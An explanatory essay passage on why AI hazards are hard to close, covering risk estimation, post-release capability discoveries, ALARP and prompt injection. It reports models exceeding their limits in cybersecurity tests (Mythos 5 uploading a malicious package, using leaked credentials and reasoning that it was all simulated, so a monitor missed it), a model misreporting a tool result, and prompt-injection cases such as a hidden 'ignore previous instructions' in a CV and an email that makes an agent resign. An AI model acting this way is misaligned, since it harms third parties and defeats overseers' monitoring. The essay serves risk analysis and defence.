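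This works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the estimate can become very unstable if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort toward partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

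These methods make it easier to measure a rate for a given request, and they may soon make bounds of one in a million routine. The developer still has to decide which requests to measure, and an attacker can choose one the developer didn't measure.

### Proof and inspection

A mathematical proof covers every input, including those that an attacker might choose. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and a handful of inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One proof showed how a network would always respond to a distant, much slower aircraft.

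They also showed that proving such properties is NP-complete, which means that every known general method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Later tools handle larger networks, but frontier models are still many orders of magnitude larger, and no one has proved a useful safety property of a whole frontier model.

The other obstacle is deciding what to prove, and faster proof methods would not remove it. An engineer can define "distant" and "slower" with numbers. Nobody has a formula for "helps someone attack a hospital", since the same description of a software flaw might help the hospital's staff fix it. A developer could try to prove that the model never produces certain phrases, but attackers would ask for other phrases.

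Proof is more useful for the ordinary software around a model. In the earlier example of an agent that orders supplies, engineers might prove that the program controlling its permissions never releases the company's card number. That proof would support a claim about one narrow hazard, and it would hold even if a stranger tricked the agent with instructions hidden in a web page.

Inspecting a model is difficult for a different reason. It has no design drawing to be checked against, as a drone's charging circuit does. Its developer can read every number in the model, but nobody knows what most of them do. Interpretability researchers try to find out by translating the model's internal activity into concepts people understand.

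Inspecting a model's internal computation can reveal things that ordinary tests miss. In one case in the Opus 4.6 system card, a software tool returned the wrong answer to a mathematics problem, 492 instead of 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. This looked like deliberate deception, but when Anthropic's researchers traced the computation, they found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and had fallen back on that result. This ruled out the most worrying explanation for the false report, but a smaller concern remained because the researchers also found that features associated with deception became active after the model gave the answer.

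Such findings can support testing but cannot yet replace it, because inspection tools themselves need verification. If a tool finds no sign of deception, the model may be honest or the tool may have missed something, and developers don't know how often the tool misses. A tool can also mislead. In the same episode, Anthropic used an "activation oracle", a version of Opus 4.6 trained to describe the model's internal activity in words. Just after the false report, the oracle described the model as trying to give a subtly wrong answer. On its own, that description would have suggested deliberate deception, which the traced computation did not support.

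### Claims that a developer can verify

Some safety targets cannot be tested directly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the system's yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. The paper instead sketches an argument that the model isn't capable enough to cause one.

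That argument works only for models without the dangerous capability. A model that is good at finding flaws in hospital software has that capability, so its developer must show that the safeguards are strong enough. Buhl and colleagues accept that researchers don't yet know how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

They also say that every safety claim should state the system, the way people will use it and the assumptions behind it. This is good advice for the verification field of a hazard log. In the invented hospital entry, that field mentioned only four weeks of attempts by hired testers. A claim that the developer could defend might look like this:

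| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Model 4.1 with filter 7 |
| Use | The chat product, without tools that run code |
| Failure rate | Below one in a million for requests like those received in March, at 95% confidence |
| Attacker effort | Ten security professionals worked for 1,600 hours in total and did not get past the safeguards |
| Test conditions | Requests copied from real traffic where possible; the model identified 20% of the others as tests |

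The failure rate and the attacker effort need separate rows because neither implies the other. The rate comes from ordinary traffic, in which hardly anyone is trying to attack a hospital. People who were trying spent the 1,600 hours, but their result doesn't cover a criminal group that spends 16,000 hours or has better methods. The claim would no longer cover the product if it gained a tool that runs code.

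Whether a claim of this kind is adequate depends on the hazard. If the worst outcome is that a customer gets a wrong delivery date, a bound of one in a million is more than enough, and the third step of the argument is false. For many accidents in which nobody is trying to cause harm, a developer can get a useful bound by testing on real traffic. The third step is much stronger for an attack on a hospital. The developer can show that the safeguards resist a stated amount of effort, but it has no sound way to turn that result into the probability that someone will get through and kill patients. An accurate log would still list that probability as "unknown" after testing was finished.

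## Capabilities and hazards found after release

Users keep discovering what a model can do after pre-release testing ends. The fourth step of the argument against closing AI hazards is that these discoveries undo earlier assessments. But having to reopen the hospital entry in March would not by itself show that the developer was wrong to close it in January. The strength of this step depends on how frequent and serious such discoveries are.

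### Three kinds of later discovery

After release, people may find a hazard that is missing from the log or learn that a listed hazard is rated too low. They may also find something new because the system has changed.

| Discovery | In the drone | In an AI system | Was the original assessment wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hazard | A damaged pack gives off toxic gas in a closed hangar, and no entry mentions gas | A chatbot reinforces a user's delusions, and no entry mentions delusions | Yes, it was incomplete |
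| Underrated risk | The cut-off circuit sticks in freezing weather | Attackers need one day to beat a filter that resisted testers for four weeks | Yes, the rating was too low |
| Changed system | The purchasing department switches to a cheaper circuit board | The developer gives the model a tool that runs code | No, it described a different system |

Anthropic's Fable models are a real example of a system that changed. The company sells its most capable models in pairs with identical weights. It sells Fable models to the general public with extra safeguards, and offers Mythos models to vetted users with some of those safeguards relaxed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 did not. A hospital-attack entry for Fable 5 would therefore need a new assessment before it could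 cover Fable 5.1, even if the old rating was right for Fable 5.

A discovery is harder to classify when a customer connects the model to their own software, because the developer's product has not changed but the customer has built a new system around it. A developer that sells a programming interface for building agents should expect agents, and a log entry that ignores them is incomplete. If the customer uses a kind of tool that did not exist at release, it seems fairer to say that the system has changed.

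*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that developers need to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. According to the paper, methods for anticipating misuse are immature because a frontier model's capabilities depend on prompts, tools and context. It also says that most organizations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Developers' logs are therefore probably missing some hazards that nobody looked for.

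### How an unchanged model comes to do more

A model's weights stay fixed after release unless someone trains it further. Its answers also depend on the request, the software around the model and the amount of computation that a user pays for. Elicitation is the effort to find out what a model can do when these conditions are favorable. Users can get more from the same weights in several ways:

- They can write better prompts, for instance by including a few solved examples or asking the model to work step by step. The model then uses its own intermediate steps as input for the later ones.
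- They can add tools, such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that runs code.
- They can spend more computation on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or try many times.
- They can set up a team of agents, in which one copy of the model divides the work and other copies do the parts.

Repeated attempts can make a large difference. If a model solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

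1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The user still has to recognize the right answer among 100 candidates. That can be difficult for a medical diagnosis, but it is easy for many software attacks, because the attacker can see whether an attempt got into the target. A patient attacker may therefore succeed most of the time at a task for which a tester reports a 2% success rate.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such improvements on a common scale. For a model trained with an amount of computation C, it estimates the computation C′ that would have been needed to match the improved model's benchmark performance without the improvement. The ratio C′/C is the "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised performance on that benchmark as much as training with five times the computation would have.

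| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the request | More than 26 on one language benchmark | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Working step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times higher |
| Further training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates | About the same |
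| 100 attempts, with a trained checker choosing the best | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times higher |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times higher |

Improvements that needed further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many more people could afford to improve a frontier model than to build one.

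These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers, ran no experiments, and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tools into their products, so a current assessment covers much of what a 2023 assessment would have missed.

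Additions still matter, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June, gives scores for Mythos 5 and the weaker Opus 4.8 under different conditions:

| Test | What was added | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | Tools | 49.8% → 57.9% | 59.0% → 64.5% |
| Questions about scientific charts (CharXiv) | Tools | 80.5% → 89.9% | 88.9% → 93.5% |
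| Finding obscure facts on the web (BrowseComp) | A team of agents instead of one | 84.3% → 88.5% | 88.0% → 93.3% |
| Rebuilding a program from its behavior (ProgramBench) | Up to five working sessions instead of one | 79% → 88% | 84% → 93% |

On every test except the academic questions, Opus 4.8 with the addition beat Mythos 5 without it. A developer who tested Opus 4.8 alone and concluded that it was below some dangerous level of skill might have been wrong about the same model with a few tools. Extra effort helps less when a model is already near the top of the scale. For example, Mythos 5 scored 98.3% on problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad at low effort and 99.8% at higher settings.

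Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the level of capability thought to be dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at the capability reached with 100 units of training computation, and users can improve a released model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. The developer should then add the safeguards at 20 units. The fivefold figure is hard to choose because it has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

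Better testing before release would also narrow the gap, but testers can try only a small share of the ways to use a model. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of attempts to use GPT-5 in research, warns that results may depend on fine details of the prompt and the follow-up. A model that fails a test may therefore still be able to do the task if prompted differently.

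### Discoveries in 2026

One unexpected result concerned the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed, so two different points never land in the same place.

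Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, was using Fable 5 to work on the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July 2026, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. This produced a map in three dimensions whose determinant is −2 everywhere, although it sends three different points to the same point (Fortune, 2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a computer-checked proof in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, shows that anyone can check the map with a short calculation. Brute force was highly unlikely to find it, because 1,329 coefficients have to vanish at once and a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

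Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, published 40 days earlier, reports three mathematics tests. One used the Olympiad problems. On the other two, the model answered 78.5% of questions drawn from recent research papers and 55.0% of a set of 25 research-level problems. None of the tests required the model to settle an open question. The card was incomplete because it did not record this ability, but it was not wrong, since it did not rule the ability out.

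Scores on problems with known answers gave little indication that the model could solve an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The counterexample it found harms nobody, so it doesn't belong in a hazard log, but a model's scores on known software flaws could similarly give little indication of whether it can find an unknown one in a hospital's systems. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic tests hacking skills much more thoroughly than mathematics. The discovery also depended on someone asking the right question, and Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting it.

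Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found a fourth in August. In the tests, which an outside partner had built, each model was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

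Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model then used to get into a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated, despite clear evidence to the contrary.

The incidents mainly reflected a known risk that Anthropic had underrated. The June system card had reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, but rated the risk from misaligned behavior "very low". Anthropic later called the incidents more severe than anything in its earlier system cards, though not a new type of failure, and acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us". It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate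 solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. When it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

In its August 2026 risk report, published about two months after the system card, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it attributed the change to uncertainty rather than new evidence. This distinction is rather weak, because the incidents made the company less certain.

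A hazard was probably missing as well. Anthropic concedes that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. A broad entry such as "the model acts recklessly" would have covered the incidents, but a narrower one such as "a partner's test environment is connected to the internet" would have been new to the log. Whether a hazard counts as new, like whether it counts as eliminated, depends on how someone words the entry.

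These incidents are weaker evidence about risks to the public than they may appear, because they took place in tests without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed. But a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. In August, the UK AI Security Institute also reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 in a separate test, where the institute's staff had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

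A developer can also underrate a risk because a safeguard isn't running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, says that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and revised its past rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. The Next Web reports that 133 million contractor conversations ran without bioweapon filters. This case offers little evidence of a difficulty special to AI, because an inspection could have found that the safeguard was missing from some of the traffic, just as an inspector can check that each drone has its charging circuit.

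These examples show that a developer can test a model extensively, write down a hazard, and still be seriously wrong about it within weeks. They all involve one developer, so they cannot show how often such discoveries happen.

### Estimating what is missing from the log

A developer with a large collection of incident reports could try to estimate how much is missing from its log. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published their solution in 1953.

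Suppose that the developer sorts 10,000 reports by type of hazard and finds 40 types that appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of an unlisted type is:

number of types seen once / number of reports = 40/10,000 = 0.4%

If any one of the 10,000 reports had arrived last, it would have looked new only if no other report was of the same type. That is true of 40 reports, or 0.4%.

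On this estimate, about 20 of the next 5,000 reports will concern unlisted types of hazard. Those reports could describe 20 different hazards or the same hazard 20 times, so the estimate measures how often unlisted types will be reported, not how many there are.

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, two specialists in software reliability, found a way to put an upper limit on the failure rate instead. Suppose that a program starts with N faults, and that engineers correctly repair each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ is still present after time t with probability e^(−λt). On average, it therefore adds this much to the failure rate:

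λ × e^(−λt)

A fault that causes frequent failures has probably been found by then, and one that causes very few adds little. The largest possible contribution comes from a fault with λ = 1/t, and it equals 1/(e × t), where e is about 2.718. For N faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most:

N/(e × t)

With 100 faults and 90 days of use, the limit is 100/(2.718 × 90), or about 0.41 failures a day, which is roughly one every two and a half days. The limit would fall to one failure a year after about 37 years of use. The true rate may be much lower, because the formula assumes the worst possible set of faults.

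Both methods can work for a stable product whose failures people notice. A frontier model breaks their assumptions in several ways.

The way customers use a model changes. If they move from chatting with it to letting it run programs, a hazard that almost never arose in chat may arise every day. The 10,000 old reports then describe a mix of uses that no longer exists, and months of trouble-free chat do not count toward t for the new use.

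Misuse is also hidden, because a criminal who gets help with an attack won't report it the way a customer might report a rude answer. A developer that searches its own records can still miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and that search missed a set of relevant ones. It did not find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found no other case as severe. The Bishop and Bloomfield formula assumes that engineers notice and repair each fault at its first failure, but this failure went unnoticed for seven months.

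A third difficulty is that the rarest harms may matter most. An unlisted hazard that could kill a thousand people would matter far more than 20 reports about rude answers. But if it accounts for one report in a million, it has only a 0.5% chance of appearing in the next 5,000 reports, and the Good-Turing estimate would be nearly the same whether or not it existed.

Developers replace models within months. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5 on 9 June and the one for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. Some experience carries over, because related models share many weaknesses, but a new version can bring new hazards for which there is no earlier evidence.

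The estimates are still useful for accidents that customers notice and report. If 0.4% of reports describe a new type of accident in both March and June, the log is not getting closer to complete. A low figure would be reassuring about common accidents but would provide almost no information about the risk of a hospital attack.

### Looking for hazards before they appear

Engineers can also search for missing hazards by studying how a system works. One method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described in a handbook by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, so it can find hazards even when every part of a system works as designed.

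Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a map of who or what controls each process, and what feedback the controller gets.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could be unsafe if nobody took it, if someone took it wrongly, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon.
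4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

Mylius applied the method to a published outline of a safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company, and found possible causes of harm in people, organizations and software. A model might persuade the person who reviews its work. Security staff might lack the authority to insist on a shutdown, especially when others want to finish an urgent project. A software bug might make a command fail without anyone knowing, because nothing checked the result. The outline did not claim to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same problems.

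The finding about missing checks fits the Anthropic incidents well. If someone had applied STPA to the partner's tests, they would have listed "disconnect the test environment from the internet" as a control action and had to ask how anyone would know if it had not been done. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Such an analysis need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

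STPA is much less useful for discovering what a model can do. An analyst can ask what would happen if a model could defeat a safeguard, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it can. STPA would probably have revealed the open internet connection, but not how Mythos 5 would reason once online. The method also gives no probabilities or estimate of how many hazards remain. Mylius took the list of threats as given, worked through one of its 18 hazards, and had no inside information from a developer.

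### The comparison with aircraft

Regulators certify aircraft even though some hazards only appear in service. The Boeing 737 MAX received its American certification in 2017, and regulators around the world grounded it in 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people. The crashes did not make certifying aircraft pointless, and a hazard found after an AI model's release does not by itself make the earlier assessment worthless.

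This is a good objection to the simplest version of the fourth step, because engineers can responsibly approve a system without knowing every hazard, as long as they know enough about the serious ones and keep looking. But a frontier model lacks several of the conditions that make this reasonable for an airliner.

An airliner's crew is trained to stay within set limits on its weight, speed and altitude. A general-purpose model has no such limits, which is why Khlaaf would assess it one application at a time. Airlines also fly the same basic design for decades, so t, the operating time in the Bishop and Bloomfield formula, becomes large. A crash is hard to hide, and investigators usually recover the wreckage. Users of a model can discover after its release that a new way of phrasing an instruction lets it do something its developers never tested, which does not happen with an airliner.

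Developers can make some AI products more like the aircraft case. Suppose a transit company uses a model only to answer questions about bus times, gives it no tools, keeps the same version for five years and reviews the complaints. The company will still get surprises, but most will be minor and its original assessment may hold up well, so the fourth step fails for this product.

The case against closing hazards is much stronger for a general-purpose agent that anyone can rent, connect to new tools and run for days. A careful assessment of such an agent can still miss a severe hazard, and neither the number of past reports nor a few months without reports would reveal the mistake. The January assessment still has value, but a developer has no good way to tell how long it will stay valid. Anyone who marks the hospital hazard "closed" in January is relying partly on a guess about what people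 will learn by March.

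## Accepting the risk that remains

A developer could admit that it doesn't know what people will learn by March, and still release the model in January because a senior executive has accepted the uncertainty. The fifth step of the argument against closing AI hazards is that accepting a risk cannot make up for what nobody knows about it. An executive's approval doesn't make a model less dangerous, but whether anyone can responsibly accept a risk of unknown size is a harder question.

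### Acceptable risk and safety

The Department of Defense defines an acceptable risk as one that the proper authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". It defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. After the program executive officer signs for the drone's test flight, the risk of a fatal fire is acceptable. But the battery can still burn, so the drone, like most useful machines, isn't safe by the second definition.

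Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that although the military standard defines safety, engineers who follow it aim for acceptable risk. A named official decides which risks are acceptable. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, that judgment is based on society's moral concepts. Koopman and Widen attribute the difference to the needs of combat, where an urgent need for a weapon may justify accepting an unmitigated risk. A company that applied the military rule to a chatbot would give its executives the same discretion without the combat need that justifies it.

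A hazard can also be accepted while it is still open. *ESOH Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (Forbes, 2014) describes how the US Air Force handles a High risk discovered in a system already in service, such as an aircraft. The program manager must notify the acquisition executive and the users' representative within 24 hours. Unless either of them objects, the notification counts as interim acceptance of the risk, typically for several days. Crews can fly the aircraft during that time, even though nobody has yet reduced the hazard. If the two officials then refuse to accept the risk for longer, the Air Force has to ground the aircraft until engineers lower the risk.

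According to Forbes, fatal accidents led to the rule that a risk must be accepted before people are exposed to it. Some involved aircraft that flew tests without all their planned mitigations, and others involved vehicles that troops drove in combat while engineers were still modifying them to prevent rollovers. Under the older practice, senior managers typically saw a risk just before or after a system entered service, when they had few options except to accept it, which made their acceptance much less meaningful.

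The same military rule would affect AI developers well before a public release, because they often use their most advanced models internally first. A model that can reach a company's code and accounts exposes them to its hazards, so someone would have to accept the risk before employees start using it. Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers think companies may largely lack internal procedures for approving such use.

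### Measured and unmeasured risks

To make an informed decision, the person signing needs a claim about the risk, the evidence for it, the uncertainty that remains and the scope within which the claim holds. The two running examples differ mainly in the third of these (the test results are invented):

| | Fire in the drone's battery | Attack on a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The circuit cuts the current when a charger fails | The safeguards stop users from getting help with an attack |
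| Evidence | The circuit tripped in all 3,000 overcharge tests | Ten security professionals tried for 1,600 hours and did not get past the safeguards |
| Uncertainty | The circuit fails in less than one overcharge in 1,000, at 95% confidence | Nobody can estimate the chance that a determined attacker will succeed |
| Scope | Six drones, charged outdoors, for one test flight | Model 4.1 with filter 7, in the chat product without tools that run code |

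The officer who signs for the drone could still be wrong, for instance if the test chargers were unlike the real ones, but knows roughly how large the risk is and can compare it with other risks the program has accepted or refused. The executive who signs for the model can't make that comparison, because the executive knows only how hard ten people tested it, not how large the remaining risk is.

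Suppose an attack would kill 50 people, and the developer's experts put the chance of one in the next year anywhere between one in a million and one in ten. The expected number of deaths is then between 0.00005 and 5. An executive who would accept the lower figure might well refuse the higher one, and no available test can show which is closer to the truth. The average is about 2.5, but that is just half the higher figure, which comes from the experts' most pessimistic guess.

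An unknown probability also makes it unclear who should sign. A Catastrophic mishap can carry anything from Medium to High risk, and the signer's rank depends on the risk level. It would make sense to log the risk of the hospital attack as High until someone can justify a lower rating, as the military standard does when a program skips checks on its most critical software. Otherwise a program could have a more junior person accept the risk by learning less about it. The analogy is imperfect because a program manager can pay for the missing software checks, but nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of the hospital attack.

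### As low as reasonably practicable

The British ALARP test ("as low as reasonably practicable") gives the signer less freedom. Ziosi and colleagues describe three bands of risk. A risk in the top band is intolerable whatever the justification, while one in the bottom band can be accepted without further treatment. The owner of a risk in the middle band must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

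One way to write the condition for stopping is:

cost > k × (p₁ − p₂) × H

Here p₁ is the probability of the mishap without the extra mitigation, p₂ is the probability with it, H is the value placed on the harm, and k is a number above 1 that stands for "grossly".

Suppose that a better plug for the drone's charger costs $5,000 and lowers the chance of a fatal fire from three in 1,000 to one in 1,000. If the company values preventing a death at $10 million, the improvement is worth $20,000, so the company has to buy the plug. Removing the remaining one-in-1,000 chance would be worth $10,000. If that took a $1 million system, the company could decline to buy it, because even with k set at 10 the limit is $100,000.

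Feakins and colleagues apply this reasoning to a model that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. In their example, the developer has already trained the model on people's ratings of its answers. To reduce the remaining risk, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the risk that is left or spend more on reducing it.

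They also note that if a release has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity appears to be infinite. They think ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) eases this problem, because a risk owner can still release the model when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Under this formula, ALARP doesn't seem to help much here. If H is infinite, any reduction in probability is worth an infinite amount, so the developer must adopt every available mitigation, including not releasing the model. If H is finite but very large, the developer needs to know p₁ − p₂, which it doesn't know for the hospital attack. In practice, a developer could compare its safeguards with those of other careful companies, but that would show only that it had done as much as they had.

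Koopman and Widen argue that ALARP may be both too strict and too lax for new technology. It can require a company to keep improving a product that is already acceptable, or allow one that is still dangerous because nobody has invented a practicable way to make it safer. The intolerable band is supposed to rule out such dangerous products, but someone has to estimate how large a risk is before putting it in that band.

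### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a system that scores job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

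The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is a language for querying databases. Attackers typed SQL commands into web forms, and carelessly written websites ran them. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate so that the database never treats it as a command. Language models have no such separation. The recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection, and wants risk owners to understand that no product will remove it.

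OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks later, calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a model to attack its browser agent. In one attack, the model planted an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI retrained the agent against attacks like this one, but it expects attackers to keep adapting, as online scammers do.

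In June 2026, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* gave a proof that perfect prevention of attacks is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space, unless the architecture enforces a separation. The proof doesn't show how often attacks will succeed or how much damage they will do.

David C puts more weight on limiting the damage. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is a weak defense, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. It is safer to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with ordinary software that enforces the limits whatever the model outputs. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The recruiter's system could then return a score but not send invitations or open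 other candidates' files. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, David C suggests that the system may be the wrong place for a language model.

Some designs keep untrusted text away from the part of the agent that plans its actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a way to judge these designs by comparing an agent with a reference agent. The agent counts as secure if a prompt injection reveals nothing about the user's data that the reference agent wouldn't reveal. This guarantee is more useful than a good score on known attacks, although it covers leaks and not every harmful action. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes isolating untrusted content as effective, but notes that it makes an agent worse at combining information from several sources.

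By late 2026, attacks typed directly into a chat rarely worked on OpenAI's models, while attacks hidden in web pages, files and tool results worked more often:

| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | About 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | 0.01% | 2.87% |

The August figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the October ones follow from the robustness scores in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). If the tests were comparable, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by about a quarter in two months, but one in 35 still got through. More training data may not be enough to close the gap. Zorz's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that training on more attacks left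 some agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

The person accepting the risk also needs to know whether people or an automated system carried out the attacks. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of one set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. An executive who had seen only the human testers' result would have badly underestimated the risk.

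The risk also depends on how many times an attacker tries. VentureBeat reports, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, even at a much lower single-attempt rate. Some targets seem to resist every attempt, so the single-attempt rate alone is not enough to estimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

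Developers have therefore measured only part of the risk from prompt injection. They know how often certain attacks work, but not how many people will try them or what they will steal. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that in August OWASP, which ranks software weaknesses, kept prompt injection at the top of its list for language models. The small number of incidents is mildly reassuring, but SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and, by David C's account, peaked only around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases.

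People disagree about whether anyone should accept a risk like this. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, rejects the common argument that a defense that works 99% of the time is good enough because no security fix is perfect. Parameterised queries, correctly applied, work every time, and online databases would not be safe if these queries worked only 99% of the time.

Willison is right about an agent that can read private email and send money. But the worst result of an attack on the system that scores CVs may be that an unsuitable candidate gets an interview, and an employer can reasonably accept that risk even if attacks often succeed. The employer can base the decision on the limits to the damage, which engineers can inspect, without a precise estimate of how often attacks will work.

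OpenAI leaves part of the decision to its users. It advises them to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, to check the actions it asks them to confirm, and to give it narrow tasks. Users can refuse the risk, much as a users' representative can in the military. But someone who asks an agent to tidy an inbox is unlikely to know how often indirect attacks succeed, and the colleagues whose messages are in that inbox have no say.

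### The precaution for Claude Opus 4

Limiting the damage is much harder when the danger is the information itself. Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safety policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models. It had not established that Opus 4 had the ability, but it could no longer rule it out, so it applied the stricter protections. These included filters aimed at a narrow range of weapons questions and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it might relax them if further study showed that the model was below the threshold.

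A developer can justify such a precaution without measuring the risk precisely. Suppose that the protections cost $20 million, including the harmless questions they block, and would prevent half of the attacks that might otherwise happen. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage, the protections are worth having whenever the chance of one is above:

$20 million / (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.0004, or one in 2,500

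The developer needs to know only whether the chance could plausibly be higher than that. If its tests can't rule this out, it should put the protections in place. This is a better response to ignorance than closing the entry as "not credible", as the developer in the hospital example did in January.

The precaution also served as a kind of safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to include a margin for later gains in capability, weak testing and safeguards that people might get around. Developers often omit this margin.

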